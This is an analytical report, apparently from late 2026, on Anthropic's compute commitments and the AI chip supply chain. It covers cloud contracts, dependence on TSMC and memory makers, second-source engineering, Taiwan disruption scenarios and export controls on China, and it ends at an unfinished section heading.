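On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a company files with US regulators before it sells shares to the public. It lists minimum payments that Anthropic owes its three cloud providers even if it leaves some of their computers idle. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, Google is due $114.5 billion by 2033, Amazon $110 billion by 2036 and Microsoft $44.9 billion. The three companies' shares of this spending are 42.5, 40.8 and 16.7 per cent, which gives a concentration index of:

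42.5² + 40.8² + 16.7² = about 3,750

This is equivalent to 2.7 providers of equal size. TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google* reports that by 10 November Anthropic had raised its minimum commitments to $121.3 billion for Google and $47.2 billion for Microsoft. The index stays almost the same with these new figures.

The three minimums make up less than half of what Anthropic may spend. The next table adds its other large contracts, using the sums from October. Anthropic does not say which chips it will use under each contract, so the third column is partly inferred from earlier announcements.

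| Supplier | Sum | Main chips | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | TPU | It must pay any shortfall |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Trainium | Only after a material breach by Amazon; otherwise it must pay any shortfall |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Nvidia | Only if Microsoft breaches the contract and does not put it right |
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion in leases | TPU | Only after a default |
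| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Nvidia | Largely cancellable with 90 days' notice |
| Nscale and Lambda | Up to $86 billion | Nvidia | Either side may cancel $34.9 billion of the Lambda contract |
| AMD | Over $20 billion | AMD | Not reported |

Most of the exit terms come from CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report on a confidential draft from September. Anthropic has since enlarged several of the contracts, so the terms may have changed. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* confirms the Amazon terms from the public filing.

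### What the exit terms are worth

A minimum commitment makes a second source less useful. If Trainium turned out badly for a new model, Anthropic could move the work to TPUs, but it would still owe Amazon the rest of the $110 billion. It would in effect pay twice for the same computation, plus the cost of porting. The commitments protect the suppliers much better than they protect Anthropic. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) notes that Anthropic pays only as the providers deliver capacity. If a provider delivers late, Anthropic keeps its cash but lacks the chips it was counting on for training.

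The SpaceX contract is much easier to leave, but PitchBook (2026) reports that either side can end it. SpaceX also develops its own models, so it could decide it needs the chips itself. Ninety days is shorter than some training runs and would be very little time to find another large cluster.

Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, the easiest for it to lose, could be its largest source of rented capacity for the next three years. This is hard to see from the contract totals because they cover different periods. Spread evenly over their terms, the minimums come to about $16 billion a year for Google, $11 billion for Amazon and $7 billion for Microsoft. SpaceX's maximum of $120.5 billion covers only May 2026 to 2029, or about $33 billion a year, which is about as much as the other three combined. Actual payments will not be even, and Anthropic may never reach the maximum.

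In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5 billion of flexible computing capacity under short-term commitments, at prices well above those of its multi-year contracts. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*, this was a main reason the company went from an operating profit of nearly $1 billion in the previous quarter to an operating loss of $567 million.

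A supplier's failure can also create a right to cancel. Lambda did not secure a building lease by the agreed date, which gave both Lambda and Anthropic the right to end their $34.9 billion contract. Neither had done so by 10 November, and Anthropic said it did not currently intend to.

### Why the published totals differ

Press reports have put Anthropic's commitments at between $518 billion and $900 billion. The totals differ because the contracts grew during the autumn and because reporters counted different things.

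- **$518 billion.** This is the September figure that CNA carried. It equals the sum of the amounts then reported for six partners: $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, $161.2 billion for Broadcom, up to $84.5 billion for xAI and $20 billion for AMD. The total therefore mixes minimums with a maximum that Anthropic could largely cancel. Without xAI and AMD, 80 per cent of it remains, which matches the share that Anthropic called non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.
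- **$567 billion.** Forlini adds $417 billion of contracts that start in 2026 and 2027 to as much as $150 billion for further capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031.
- **$750 billion.** Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute*, starts from at least $475 billion of cloud services and adds leases of chips. The words "at least" are misleading here. Kahn gives $389.9 billion for the four largest cloud contracts, and the three minimums reach that sum only with SpaceX's maximum added.
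- **$800 billion.** Downing uses this round figure. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a MarketWatch estimate of $807 billion in potential spending. The contracts in the table above add up to $657 billion, and the $150 billion for later capacity brings them to $807 billion.

Anthropic left the total for its own purchase commitments and leases blank in October. On 2 November, it reported $895.4 billion as of 30 September, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* notes that this excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements without fixed sums. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the total rose to $900.9 billion on 10 November, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027.

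Even the $895.4 billion total overstates Anthropic's firm commitments. About $213.8 billion of it belongs to contracts that someone may terminate or that depend on conditions not yet met, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026). That leaves roughly $682 billion, or 76 per cent. The totals are also a poor measure of computing power because prices per chip vary widely. In June 2026 InterCapital, an investment firm, listed up to 5 gigawatts for Anthropic from Amazon and about 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs from Google and Broadcom. Amazon had the larger share by power, but in the October contracts TPUs account for two and a half times as much money as Trainium.

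### Suppliers that are also investors, sellers and rivals

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computers to Anthropic, own shares in it, sell its models to their cloud customers and develop models that compete with them. Anthropic warns in the filing that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn how its business works from its orders. Sales through the three companies' clouds made up 48 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. Anthropic could therefore lose both computing capacity and customers in a serious dispute with one of them.

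A sales shortfall could also reduce Anthropic's funding. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches set amounts of computing capacity. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Anthropic could therefore lose some of this money just when it needed help to pay its minimum commitments.

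Broadcom leases chips to Anthropic and can also finance up to $42 billion of the rent through notes at 9 per cent interest, which is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the whole amount at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion.

Other chip companies have bought shares too. Tportal's *Novi moćan AI savez* reported that in November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. AMD promised to invest up to $5 billion as well as supply chips. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, a group of business partners bought another $26 billion of shares. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) lists AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC among them,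 so Anthropic's investors now include TSMC, the foundry that all its chip designers rely on.

These stakes give the suppliers little formal control. Anthropic has created a class of non-voting shares, held mainly by its business partners, and Amazon has no board seat. Amazon's stake is capped at 12 per cent and Google's at 14.99 per cent, though each company can waive its own cap.

Investment gives a supplier a reason to keep its customer in business. At the offering price, Amazon and Google each held a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion. Amazon's stake was worth about as much as all the revenue that Anthropic has guaranteed it until 2036, and cutting Anthropic off would damage both the stake and the revenue. This is good protection against a deliberate cutoff, but weaker protection in a shortage, when Google has to choose between TPUs for Gemini and TPUs for a company of which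 it owns a small part.

Anthropic is trying to reduce this dependence with a programme called Anthropic Direct. Partners find the land, buildings and power and manage the data centres, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment. Forlini reports that Anthropic expects the programme to take a growing share of its investment. Anthropic gets computers that its rivals do not run, although the chips still come from the same factories.

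### Tracing each chip family upstream

An assessor can test whether suppliers are independent by listing the chip family behind each contract, then the companies behind each family at every later stage. The results for Anthropic are below.

| Chip family | Designer and partners | Processor dies | Packaging | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU | Google, Broadcom | TSMC | Chiefly TSMC | SK hynix, Samsung or Micron |
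| Nvidia GPU | Nvidia | TSMC | Chiefly TSMC | SK hynix, Samsung or Micron |
| Trainium | Amazon, with Marvell and Alchip | TSMC | Chiefly TSMC | SK hynix, Samsung or Micron |
| AMD GPU | AMD | TSMC | Chiefly TSMC | SK hynix, Samsung or Micron |

The families differ only in the second column. OpenAI's own chip and Meta's MTIA would not add a different foundry, because TSMC is reportedly their manufacturer too.

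The concentration index depends on whether it is calculated by supplier, chip family or foundry. For the $657 billion of contracts, with the Nscale and Lambda sum split into about $45 billion and $41 billion, the index by supplier is about 1,660, equivalent to six equal companies. By chip family, TPUs have 42 per cent, Nvidia 38, Trainium 17 and AMD 3, which raises the index to about 3,510, or 2.8 equal families. By foundry it is 10,000, which means a single foundry. The chip-family figure depends on inferred chip types, and the contract sums mix minimums and maximums, but no plausible correction would change the order of the three indices.

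Another useful measure is how much Anthropic would lose if one company stopped supplying it. Losing Amazon would affect 17 per cent of these contracts, and losing SpaceX would affect 18 per cent. Nvidia supplies the chips for the contracts with Microsoft, SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda, so losing it would affect 38 per cent. TPUs need work from both Google and Broadcom, which appear separately in the list of contracts. If either stopped, production of new TPUs would stop, and Anthropic could lose up to 42 per cent of its planned supply. Broadcom's switch chips also connect the accelerators in AMD's Helios racks, so Anthropic depends on Broadcom slightly more than that.

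These losses would take effect at different times. SpaceX could switch off chips Anthropic already uses once the notice period ended. If Nvidia or TSMC stopped deliveries, chips already in data centres would keep working, but Anthropic would lose the capacity it had planned to use for its next models.

Memory is harder to trace because the chip designers buy from more than one of the three makers and rarely disclose the proportions. If SK hynix stopped production, probably no chip family would lose all its memory, but the designers would all compete for what Samsung and Micron could make.

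Anthropic recognises the shared dependency in its IPO filing. Much of its capacity depends on a few chip and memory suppliers, most of them in East Asia, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing puts TSMC, HBM, direct leasing at the center* (Chen, 2026). The filing also warns of war, blockade, natural disaster and electricity or water failures in Taiwan, as quoted in the Tribune's *Anthropic warns TSMC disruptions could hit AI chip supply, threaten business*. Anthropic says that it did not get enough chips on time when TSMC was at times unable to meet the full demand for its capacity, and that factories outside Taiwan may not reduce the risk much in the foreseeable future.

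### How a shared factory changes the odds

Some invented numbers show how much a shared dependency matters. Suppose a developer has four sources of chips, and each fails in 5 per cent of years for reasons of its own, such as a design flaw or a contract dispute. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail in the same year is:

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00000625

This is about six in a million, or once in 160,000 years. Now suppose that all four also rely on one factory, which fails in 2 per cent of years. Either the factory fails and takes every source with it, or it keeps working and the four sources fail separately. With s for the factory's risk, p for each source's own risk and n for the number of sources, the chance of losing everything is:

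s + (1 − s) × pⁿ

For four sources this is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00000625, or just over 2 per cent. The developer would lose all its sources roughly once in 50 years, about 3,200 times as often as in the first calculation.

| Number of sources | Chance that all fail, without a shared factory | Chance that all fail, with a shared factory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 6.9% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 2.01% |
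| 4 | 0.0006% | 2.0006% |

The second source removes about two-thirds of the risk even with a shared factory, so it is well worth having. The third and fourth remove almost none, but they may still be worth having for other reasons, such as lower prices or a larger total supply.

The formula also shows that an assessor should try hardest to estimate the factory's risk. With four sources, doubling each one's own risk to 10 per cent raises the result only from 2.0006 to about 2.01 per cent, whereas doubling the factory's risk doubles the result. Time is better spent estimating the chance of an interruption at TSMC than studying the details of a fourth cloud contract, even though any estimate will be rough.

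A developer may be in trouble well before it loses every source. If each of four sources supplies a quarter of its capacity and it needs three-quarters to carry out its plans, losing any two will disrupt them. This happens in 1.4 per cent of years if failures are independent, and in 3.4 per cent with the shared factory. If the developer needs all four sources, a single failure will disrupt its plans, which happens in 18.5 per cent of years without the shared factory and 20.2 per cent with it. A developer that needs all its capacity would have fewer interruptions with one source than with four, although each would be far worse.

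Multiple suppliers can back each other up only if the developer keeps some capacity in reserve or can drop less urgent work. Anthropic had to pay high prices for short-term capacity in the third quarter, which suggests that it had little to spare and that its four chip families were doing more to increase its supply than to protect it against the loss of a supplier. It could still protect an important training run for a while by postponing other experiments, since research and serving compete for the same chips.

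Adding a second foundry would reduce the risk of losing every source at once far more than adding a fifth chip designer. Suppose two of the four sources moved to another foundry, also with a 2 per cent risk, and far enough away that one earthquake or blockade could not stop both. Each pair would then fail in about 2.2 per cent of years, and both pairs together in about 0.05 per cent, or once in 2,000 years. The calculation assumes that the two pairs share nothing else, so they would also need separate packaging lines and memory supplies.

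## How second sources are built for fabrication, packaging and memory

To move a GPU from TSMC to Samsung, Nvidia would have to redesign much of the chip, because the design files describe shapes that fit only TSMC's manufacturing process. Adding a second memory supplier requires less redesign, but that supplier's product can still fail the buyer's tests for years.

### Why a chip design fits only one foundry

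Engineers write code that describes what each part of the chip has to do, and this code can be used with any foundry. Design software then translates it into standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits, and connects them with wires. The cells come from a library for one manufacturing process, and the wiring has to follow that process's design rules, such as the minimum gap between two wires. Samsung's cells differ from TSMC's in size, speed and power use, so moving a chip from TSMC to Samsung requires a new layout and new checks that every signal arrives on time.

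The circuits that connect the processor to its memory and to other chips need even more work, because they carry very fast electrical signals and specialists tune them by hand for each process. The designer has to develop new versions or find a company that licenses them.

The designer then orders a test chip containing the riskiest circuits. Wafers spend several months in an advanced factory, so an error can delay the chip by months and require a new set of masks, the plates that carry the patterns. Early production wafers contain many faulty dies. The foundry and the designer have to trace the faults and raise the yield, and experience from the old foundry helps only partly.

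Moving a chip to a new process usually requires a new layout, even at the same foundry. TSMC described an exception in July 2026. Its planned A13 process shrinks designs for the earlier A14 to 97 per cent of their width and height, which cuts their area by 6 per cent. Customers can reuse circuit blocks because A13 is compatible with A14's design rules.

A designer can also plan for two foundries from the start. In 2015 Apple bought its A9 phone processor from both Samsung and TSMC, and the two versions differed in area by about 9 per cent. Tesla said in 2025 that both companies would make its AI5 chip, in slightly different versions. The designer pays for two layouts and two sets of masks, but already has a working version at the second foundry if the first fails. Nvidia, Google and Amazon have announced nothing similar for their leading training chips.

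### How long each step takes

| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Develop a new process, build capacity and reach high volume | 5–7 years | TSMC, on A14 |
| Bring a product to high volume at a newly chosen foundry | About 5 years | TSMC's chief executive |
| Build a factory abroad for an existing process | 4–5 years | TSMC's first Arizona factory, announced in 2020 and in volume production since late 2024 |
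| Build a packaging plant | 2–3 years | Amkor's plant in Arizona, begun in late 2025 and due to start production in early 2028 |
| Qualify a new generation of memory | 4–5 months if it passes, well over a year if it fails | Samsung |

The five-year estimate for a new foundry comes from C.C. Wei, who has an interest in making a change look difficult, and it includes the time to prepare capacity. A designer that chose a mature process with idle production lines could probably finish in two or three years, but such lines are scarce at the most advanced processes.

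### Samsung's attempts to qualify its memory

High-bandwidth memory follows an industry standard, but stacks from different makers are not freely interchangeable. A buyer tests performance, reliability and heat, according to *Samsung HBM4E prošao NVIDIA kvalifikaciju za AI GPU* (2026). The buyer also has to check that the stack works with its own processor and package. Suppliers have to repeat these tests for each accelerator generation. Cortex Advisory's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* points out that a supplier that misses one generation usually has to wait for the next.

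Samsung had been the largest memory maker for decades but initially gave HBM too little attention, so SK hynix became Nvidia's main supplier. In May 2024 Reuters reported that Samsung's HBM3 and its successor, HBM3E, had failed Nvidia's tests because of heat and power consumption, while Samsung said its testing with customers was going smoothly. But Samsung had to redesign HBM3E in 2025, and even then Nvidia used it only in some accelerators for China, according to itzine.ru's *Samsung начнёт массовое производство чипов HBM4 для Nvidia в феврале*.

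Samsung announced a 12-layer version of HBM3E in February 2024. Korean newspapers reported that it passed Nvidia's tests in September 2025, 19 months later. That month, Samsung also sent Nvidia samples of the next generation, HBM4, so approval of the older product came too late to be worth much.

A memory maker could meet the industry standard for HBM4 and still fail Nvidia's tests. The standard specifies 8 gigabits a second for each data connection, but Nvidia asked for more, and Samsung offered up to 11, according to TweakTown's *Samsung should be first with HBM4 powering NVIDIA's new Vera Rubin*. An HBM4 stack has 2,048 of these connections, so it carries about 2.0 terabytes a second at the standard speed and 2.8 at Samsung's top speed.

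Samsung passed qualification at 10 and 11 gigabits a second, The Korea Herald's *Huang confirms Vera Rubin in full production with Korean memory* reports, and began mass production in February 2026, five months after sending samples. In June, Jensen Huang said that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron had all qualified and were producing memory for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's new platform (Nyheter24's *Nvidia väljer leverantörer för ny AI-plattform* (2026)). Many earlier reports had said Micron was excluded, according to Tech Times' *Nvidia Vera Rubin Enters Full Production* (2026), so an assessor should treat unconfirmed qualification news with caution.

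The same caution applies to HBM4E, the next generation. HardverFokusz.hu's *NVIDIA-minősítést kapott a Samsung HBM4E memóriája* (2026) relays a Korean report that Samsung's version passed Nvidia's tests in late September, about four months after the first samples. Samsung had not confirmed this. *Samsung has an advantage over its rivals to supply NVHBM chips* (Shaik, 2026) reports that Nvidia is also planning a custom memory, NVHBM, for its Rubin Ultra platform. If each chip designer orders its own type, memory makers will find it harder to redirect stacks from one customer to another.

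Nvidia still depends mainly on SK hynix. Analysts estimated before production began that SK hynix would supply 60 to 70 per cent of the HBM4 for Vera Rubin, Samsung 25 to 30 per cent and Micron the rest. If SK hynix stopped, the other two would have to deliver 2.5 to 3.3 times as much as planned, an even larger increase than they would need to replace SK hynix across the whole HBM market. Because both are already qualified, Nvidia would at least avoid months of testing.

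HBM4 also gave foundries a new role in making memory. Each stack sits on a base die, which controls the memory and connects it to the processor. Samsung makes this die in its own 4-nanometre factories, while some competitors depend on outside foundries, according to TechRadar's *Samsung and Nvidia set to join forces for HBM4 memory modules*. SK hynix gets its base dies from TSMC. Because Samsung can make complete stacks without relying on Taiwan, it is a more valuable second source than its market share suggests.

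### TSMC in Arizona, and where the chips are packaged

TSMC's first Arizona factory makes 4-nanometre chips, with yields close to those in Taiwan, according to TSMC. The second will use the 3-nanometre process, Wei said on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reports that TSMC has finished the second factory's building and plans high-volume production there from the third quarter of 2027. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC will start moving equipment into a third factory in September 2027 and has begun preparing the site of a fourth.

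Many chips made in Arizona still go to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC aims to offer CoWoS and another advanced packaging method in Arizona before 2029 (정, *TSMC “美애리조나에 패키징 공장…2029년 이전 구축”*). The plant would be its first for advanced packaging outside Taiwan.

Amkor expects to open its Arizona plant a year before TSMC's, and in June 2026 it signed a ten-year agreement with TSMC to expand packaging there (Chen (2026), in *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*). CoWoS has two main steps, joining the dies to an interposer and then mounting the result on a substrate. *台積電首揭亞利桑那州先進封裝廠2029啟用 為海外首座先進封裝廠* (聯合新聞網) reports that Amkor and SPIL, a subsidiary of ASE, are to help with the second step, which frees TSMC to do more of the first. If they do only the second step, American-made AI dies will still have to go to Taiwan for the first until TSMC's Arizona plant opens.

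TSMC is also preparing a 3-nanometre factory in Japan for 2028. But its operations will stay concentrated in Taiwan, where it plans 13 new factories and packaging plants, compared with five or six abroad. It starts each new process in Taiwan because production engineers have to work closely with the research teams there.

### Samsung, Intel, Rapidus and new American memory plants

Samsung is the most experienced alternative foundry. Tech Times' *Samsung Pursues Nvidia HBM4E Supply and LP40 Foundry Work After Seoul Bilateral* (2026) reported talks about Samsung making Nvidia's LP40, a chip based on technology from Groq. Groq designs its chips to run trained models, so an agreement would not give Nvidia a second foundry for its training GPUs.

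Intel began making chips on its most advanced process, 18A, in Arizona in 2025, at first for its own PC processors. Its packaging could help AI chip designers sooner, because they can keep TSMC's dies and change only the packaging. Intel's EMIB method uses small silicon bridges in the substrate, under the edges of neighbouring dies, instead of a large interposer. TSMC's Wei told investors in July that the company's packaging shortage was holding back its customers, and he welcomed EMIB-T, a newer version of EMIB, because it would let TSMC sell more wafers.

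By October Wei was stressing competition more. He called CoWoS the customers' first choice, according to 聯合新聞網, and said that TSMC already mass-produced packages five times as large as the biggest area a lithography machine can print at once, or roughly 4,300 square millimetres. According to 华尔街见闻's transcript of the October call, he believed no other company could do this. This is a competitor's view of Intel, but package size is a useful test because a second packager limited to smaller packages cannot replace CoWoS for the largest accelerators.

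Rapidus, a company backed by the Japanese government, showed working 2-nanometre transistors in 2025 and aims for mass production in 2027. It has no record of making chips in volume, so a designer would take a large risk by relying on it for an important product.

SK hynix plans to package HBM in Indiana from 2028, but the memory dies would still come mainly from South Korea. The plant would therefore protect buyers against packaging problems but much less against the loss of Korean factories. Micron is building memory factories in Idaho, which will add a source of the dies themselves.

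### Another site or another company

| Risk | Second TSMC site abroad | Second foundry abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake or blockade in Taiwan | Reduces it if the site can finish chips alone | Reduces it if packaging and memory also avoid Taiwan |
| Fault in TSMC's process | Little help if both sites use the same process | Reduces it |
| TSMC raises prices or serves other customers first | No help | Reduces it |
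| Loss of ASML's machines or spare parts | No help | No help |

A second site run by the same foundry is easier for the chip designer than a second foundry, because the existing layout needs few changes if the process is the same. Chips from TSMC's Arizona plant can therefore reach customers years before chips redesigned for Intel or Samsung could, but only a redesign gives the designer another seller to negotiate with.

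Terafab, the chip factory that Elon Musk's companies are planning in Texas, could become either another TSMC site or a new, independent foundry. TSMC is discussing whether to use part of it, but Wei insists that TSMC would have to run any shared plant. Musk wants Terafab to operate independently and expects volume production in the second half of 2028, though he admits the date is very uncertain. As a new foundry, it would face the difficulties of developing a process and winning customers' trust.

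### What governments pay

The US government awarded TSMC's Arizona subsidiary $6.6 billion under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories, according to eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026). TSMC has since raised its planned Arizona investment to $265 billion, so the grant covers only about 2.5 per cent. A tax credit is worth much more, because companies that begin building before the end of 2026 can get back 35 per cent of qualifying investment. In July Taiwan's government approved a $20 billion payment by TSMC to its Arizona subsidiary for a factory and a packaging plant (Han, *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion Arizona expansion*, 2026). If it all qualified, the credit would be $7 billion, more than the whole CHIPS grant.

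The United States and Taiwan reached a further agreement in January 2026. HotHardware's *TSMC May Build 12 Arizona Chip Fabs And 4 Packaging Plants* reports $250 billion in new direct investment, another $250 billion in credit guarantees, and a tariff of no more than 15 per cent on Taiwanese goods. It attributes the whole investment to TSMC, but TSMC's own announcements are more consistent with a collective pledge by Taiwanese companies.

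Other governments and companies have made similar bargains. In 2025, the US government paid for a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel with money it had already promised as subsidies. By late 2025, Japan planned to support Rapidus with about 2.9 trillion yen (nearly $19 billion at the time).

If subsidies cover only construction, customers and shareholders bear the higher running costs. TSMC expects its new foreign factories to lower its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and by 3 to 4 later. On its third-quarter revenue of $46.7 billion, the later reduction would be $1.4 billion to $1.9 billion a quarter. TSMC can easily afford this with a gross margin of 66 per cent, but a weaker foundry could not.

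### If supplies from Taiwan stopped

Suppose a blockade stopped all exports from Taiwan in late 2026. Clusters already in use would keep running, and Samsung, Micron and Intel could keep producing while they had materials. TSMC's Arizona factory could keep making 4-nanometre dies, but designers could not turn most of them into AI chips because the main CoWoS packaging lines are in Taiwan. Sales of new accelerators would continue for perhaps a few months, from stocks and chips already packaged, and then largely stop outside China. SK hynix would also run out of base dies for HBM4.

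A one-year stoppage would greatly reduce the supply of new computing power for AI training. Voronoi's shipment figures for late 2025 imply that designers other than Huawei were selling or installing about 17.5 million H100-equivalents a year, almost as many as the roughly 20 million sold in total by the end of 2025. The loss would be larger at 2026 production rates.

If TSMC keeps to its schedule, the United States should be able to make and package advanced AI chips by 2029 without sending them to Taiwan, though it would still have much less capacity than Taiwan. In 2025 TSMC expected Arizona to have about 30 per cent of its capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips once it had completed the factories it was then planning. A chip designer's share of the Arizona output would depend on its contracts and perhaps on the US government's priorities.

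A blockade could stop production without damaging any factory, because Taiwan imports nearly all its energy. In April 2026, when conflict in the Middle East threatened gas supplies, the government said it had secured enough liquefied gas to last through at least May. TSMC expected no near-term disruption and holds stocks of helium and other gases from several regions. An earthquake would probably cause a shorter interruption. TSMC had more than 70 per cent of its equipment working again within ten hours of the strong earthquake in April 2024.

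Published estimates of the wider damage rest on very different assumptions:

- The Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, estimated in 2021 that losing all Taiwanese foundries for a year would cost electronics makers $490 billion in revenue. Permanent replacement would take at least three years and $350 billion. The figures predate the AI boom, and TSMC's plan to spend $265 billion in Arizona alone suggests that the replacement cost is now too low.
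- Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated in 2022 that a blockade would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, before any sanctions or military response.
- Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war would cost about $10 trillion, or 10 per cent of world output, and a blockade about 5 per cent. Its war scenario includes a collapse in trade with China and a financial shock, so the figure should not be read as the cost of lost chips.

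### Stages with no second source in sight

None of the projects described above reduces the dependence on ASML, because TSMC, Samsung, Intel, Rapidus and the leading memory makers all use its EUV machines. ASML in turn relies on two German companies for which it has no alternative supplier. Zeiss makes the mirrors that guide the light, polished to an accuracy of less than a nanometre, and Trumpf makes the powerful lasers. ASML's newest machines, called High-NA, print finer patterns but cost more than €350 million each. TSMC does not plan to adopt them until 2030, which saves money but leaves it using older ASML machines.

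Lasertec, a Japanese company, makes the only commercial machines that inspect EUV masks with EUV light. The food company Ajinomoto supplies nearly all the insulating film in the substrates under advanced processors.

Losing a machine maker would take effect more slowly than losing Taiwan. Foundries could keep using the EUV machines they already had, but they could not equip new factories, and their existing output would gradually fall without ASML's engineers and spare parts. But factories use up Ajinomoto's film with every substrate, so if deliveries stopped, packaging would end as soon as the stocks ran out.

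## How states restrict supply through export controls, and what that has achieved

A government with authority over a chokepoint can cut a rival off from an input or use information from suppliers to learn who is buying it and how much. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, call the first the chokepoint effect and the second the panopticon effect. One of the paper's two case studies is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. The US government used SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money, and the United States and Europe later pressured SWIFT into disconnecting Iranian banks.

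"Weaponized Interdependence" (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that to cut off a rival's access to a network, a state needs legal authority over the network's central companies and domestic institutions able to use that authority. The central companies in the chip supply chain are in several countries, so a government that wants to deny chips to a rival usually needs help from other governments.

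### What governments restrict, and whose help they need

China is the main target of these controls and also imposes some of its own. The table shows the most important restrictions in force in early December 2026.

| Input | Where the main suppliers are | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Designed in the United States, made in Taiwan | US licence for sales to China; case-by-case review up to the level of Nvidia's H200 |
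| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, United States | US restrictions on sales to China since December 2024 |
| EUV machines | Netherlands | No Dutch exports to China since 2019 |
| Older lithography machines (DUV) | Netherlands, Japan | Dutch licence for the most advanced models since 2023 |
| Gallium | China | Chinese licence for all exports; none for US military use |

The US foreign direct product rule applies US export law to certain goods made abroad with American technology, so the United States can restrict memory that Samsung makes in South Korea. The United States still relies on foreign governments to help enforce the rule, and its legal claim is weaker the less American technology a product contains. ASML makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego, which gives the US government some leverage over the company, but American chipmakers also need ASML's machines.

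If only one country restricts a product, the buyer can turn to a supplier elsewhere. American makers of etching and deposition tools have complained for years that Japanese rivals could take their place in China. Japan introduced its own controls on 23 types of equipment in 2023.

### Stockpiling before the memory rule

Chinese buyers had expected the US restrictions on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for months. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped them 7 million HBM stacks in December 2024, for about $1.4 billion. The world market averaged $1.5 billion a month that year.

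Huawei's Ascend 910C carries eight stacks, so 7 million stacks would supply 875,000 of these accelerators. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former US congressman, puts Huawei's shipments in China at 572,000 accelerators in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the stacks bought in one month would last about nine months. They could last longer, because some Huawei chips carry less memory, or run out sooner if other Chinese designers used some of them.

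Chinese chipmakers also stocked up on lithography machines. DUV machines print with deep-ultraviolet light, which has a longer wavelength than EUV and produces coarser patterns. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026) reports that China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 per cent in 2022 to 40 per cent in 2024. By one estimate, China's stock of DUV machines has more than doubled since the end of 2023 and now stands at 340 or more.

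A stockpile of chipmaking machines is more useful than a stockpile of memory chips, because the machines can make chips for many years. But they need repairs, spare parts and software updates, so supporters of tighter controls want to restrict servicing as well as sales.

### How much computing power China has

Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or about 1 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone had about 5 million. China's share has fallen over time, but the fall does not measure the effect of export controls, because American companies were also spending far more on data centres.

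The estimate leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI cites research by Grunewald and Fist, who estimate that more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s reached China in 2024 despite the controls. It also cites press reports of shipments worth several billion dollars in 2025. If smugglers brought in 200,000 H100s over the two years, China's share of the world total would rise only from about 5 to 6 per cent. The total itself would not change, because Epoch AI bases it on the designers' sales and so already counts these chips under other owners. Smuggling matters a great deal to a single developer that needs 20,000 good chips, but it is too small to close a gap of several million.

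The estimate also excludes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. This is legally and physically easier to obtain than smuggled chips, and may have added more.

According to Epoch AI, Huawei overtook Nvidia during 2025 as the largest source of AI computing power in China. Huawei moved ahead partly because Nvidia's official exports had stopped after the US government tightened controls on the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Epoch AI's comparison uses theoretical speed, and DeepSeek's reported trouble with Huawei's Ascend chips suggests that they were less useful in practice than that speed implies.

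### What limits Chinese production

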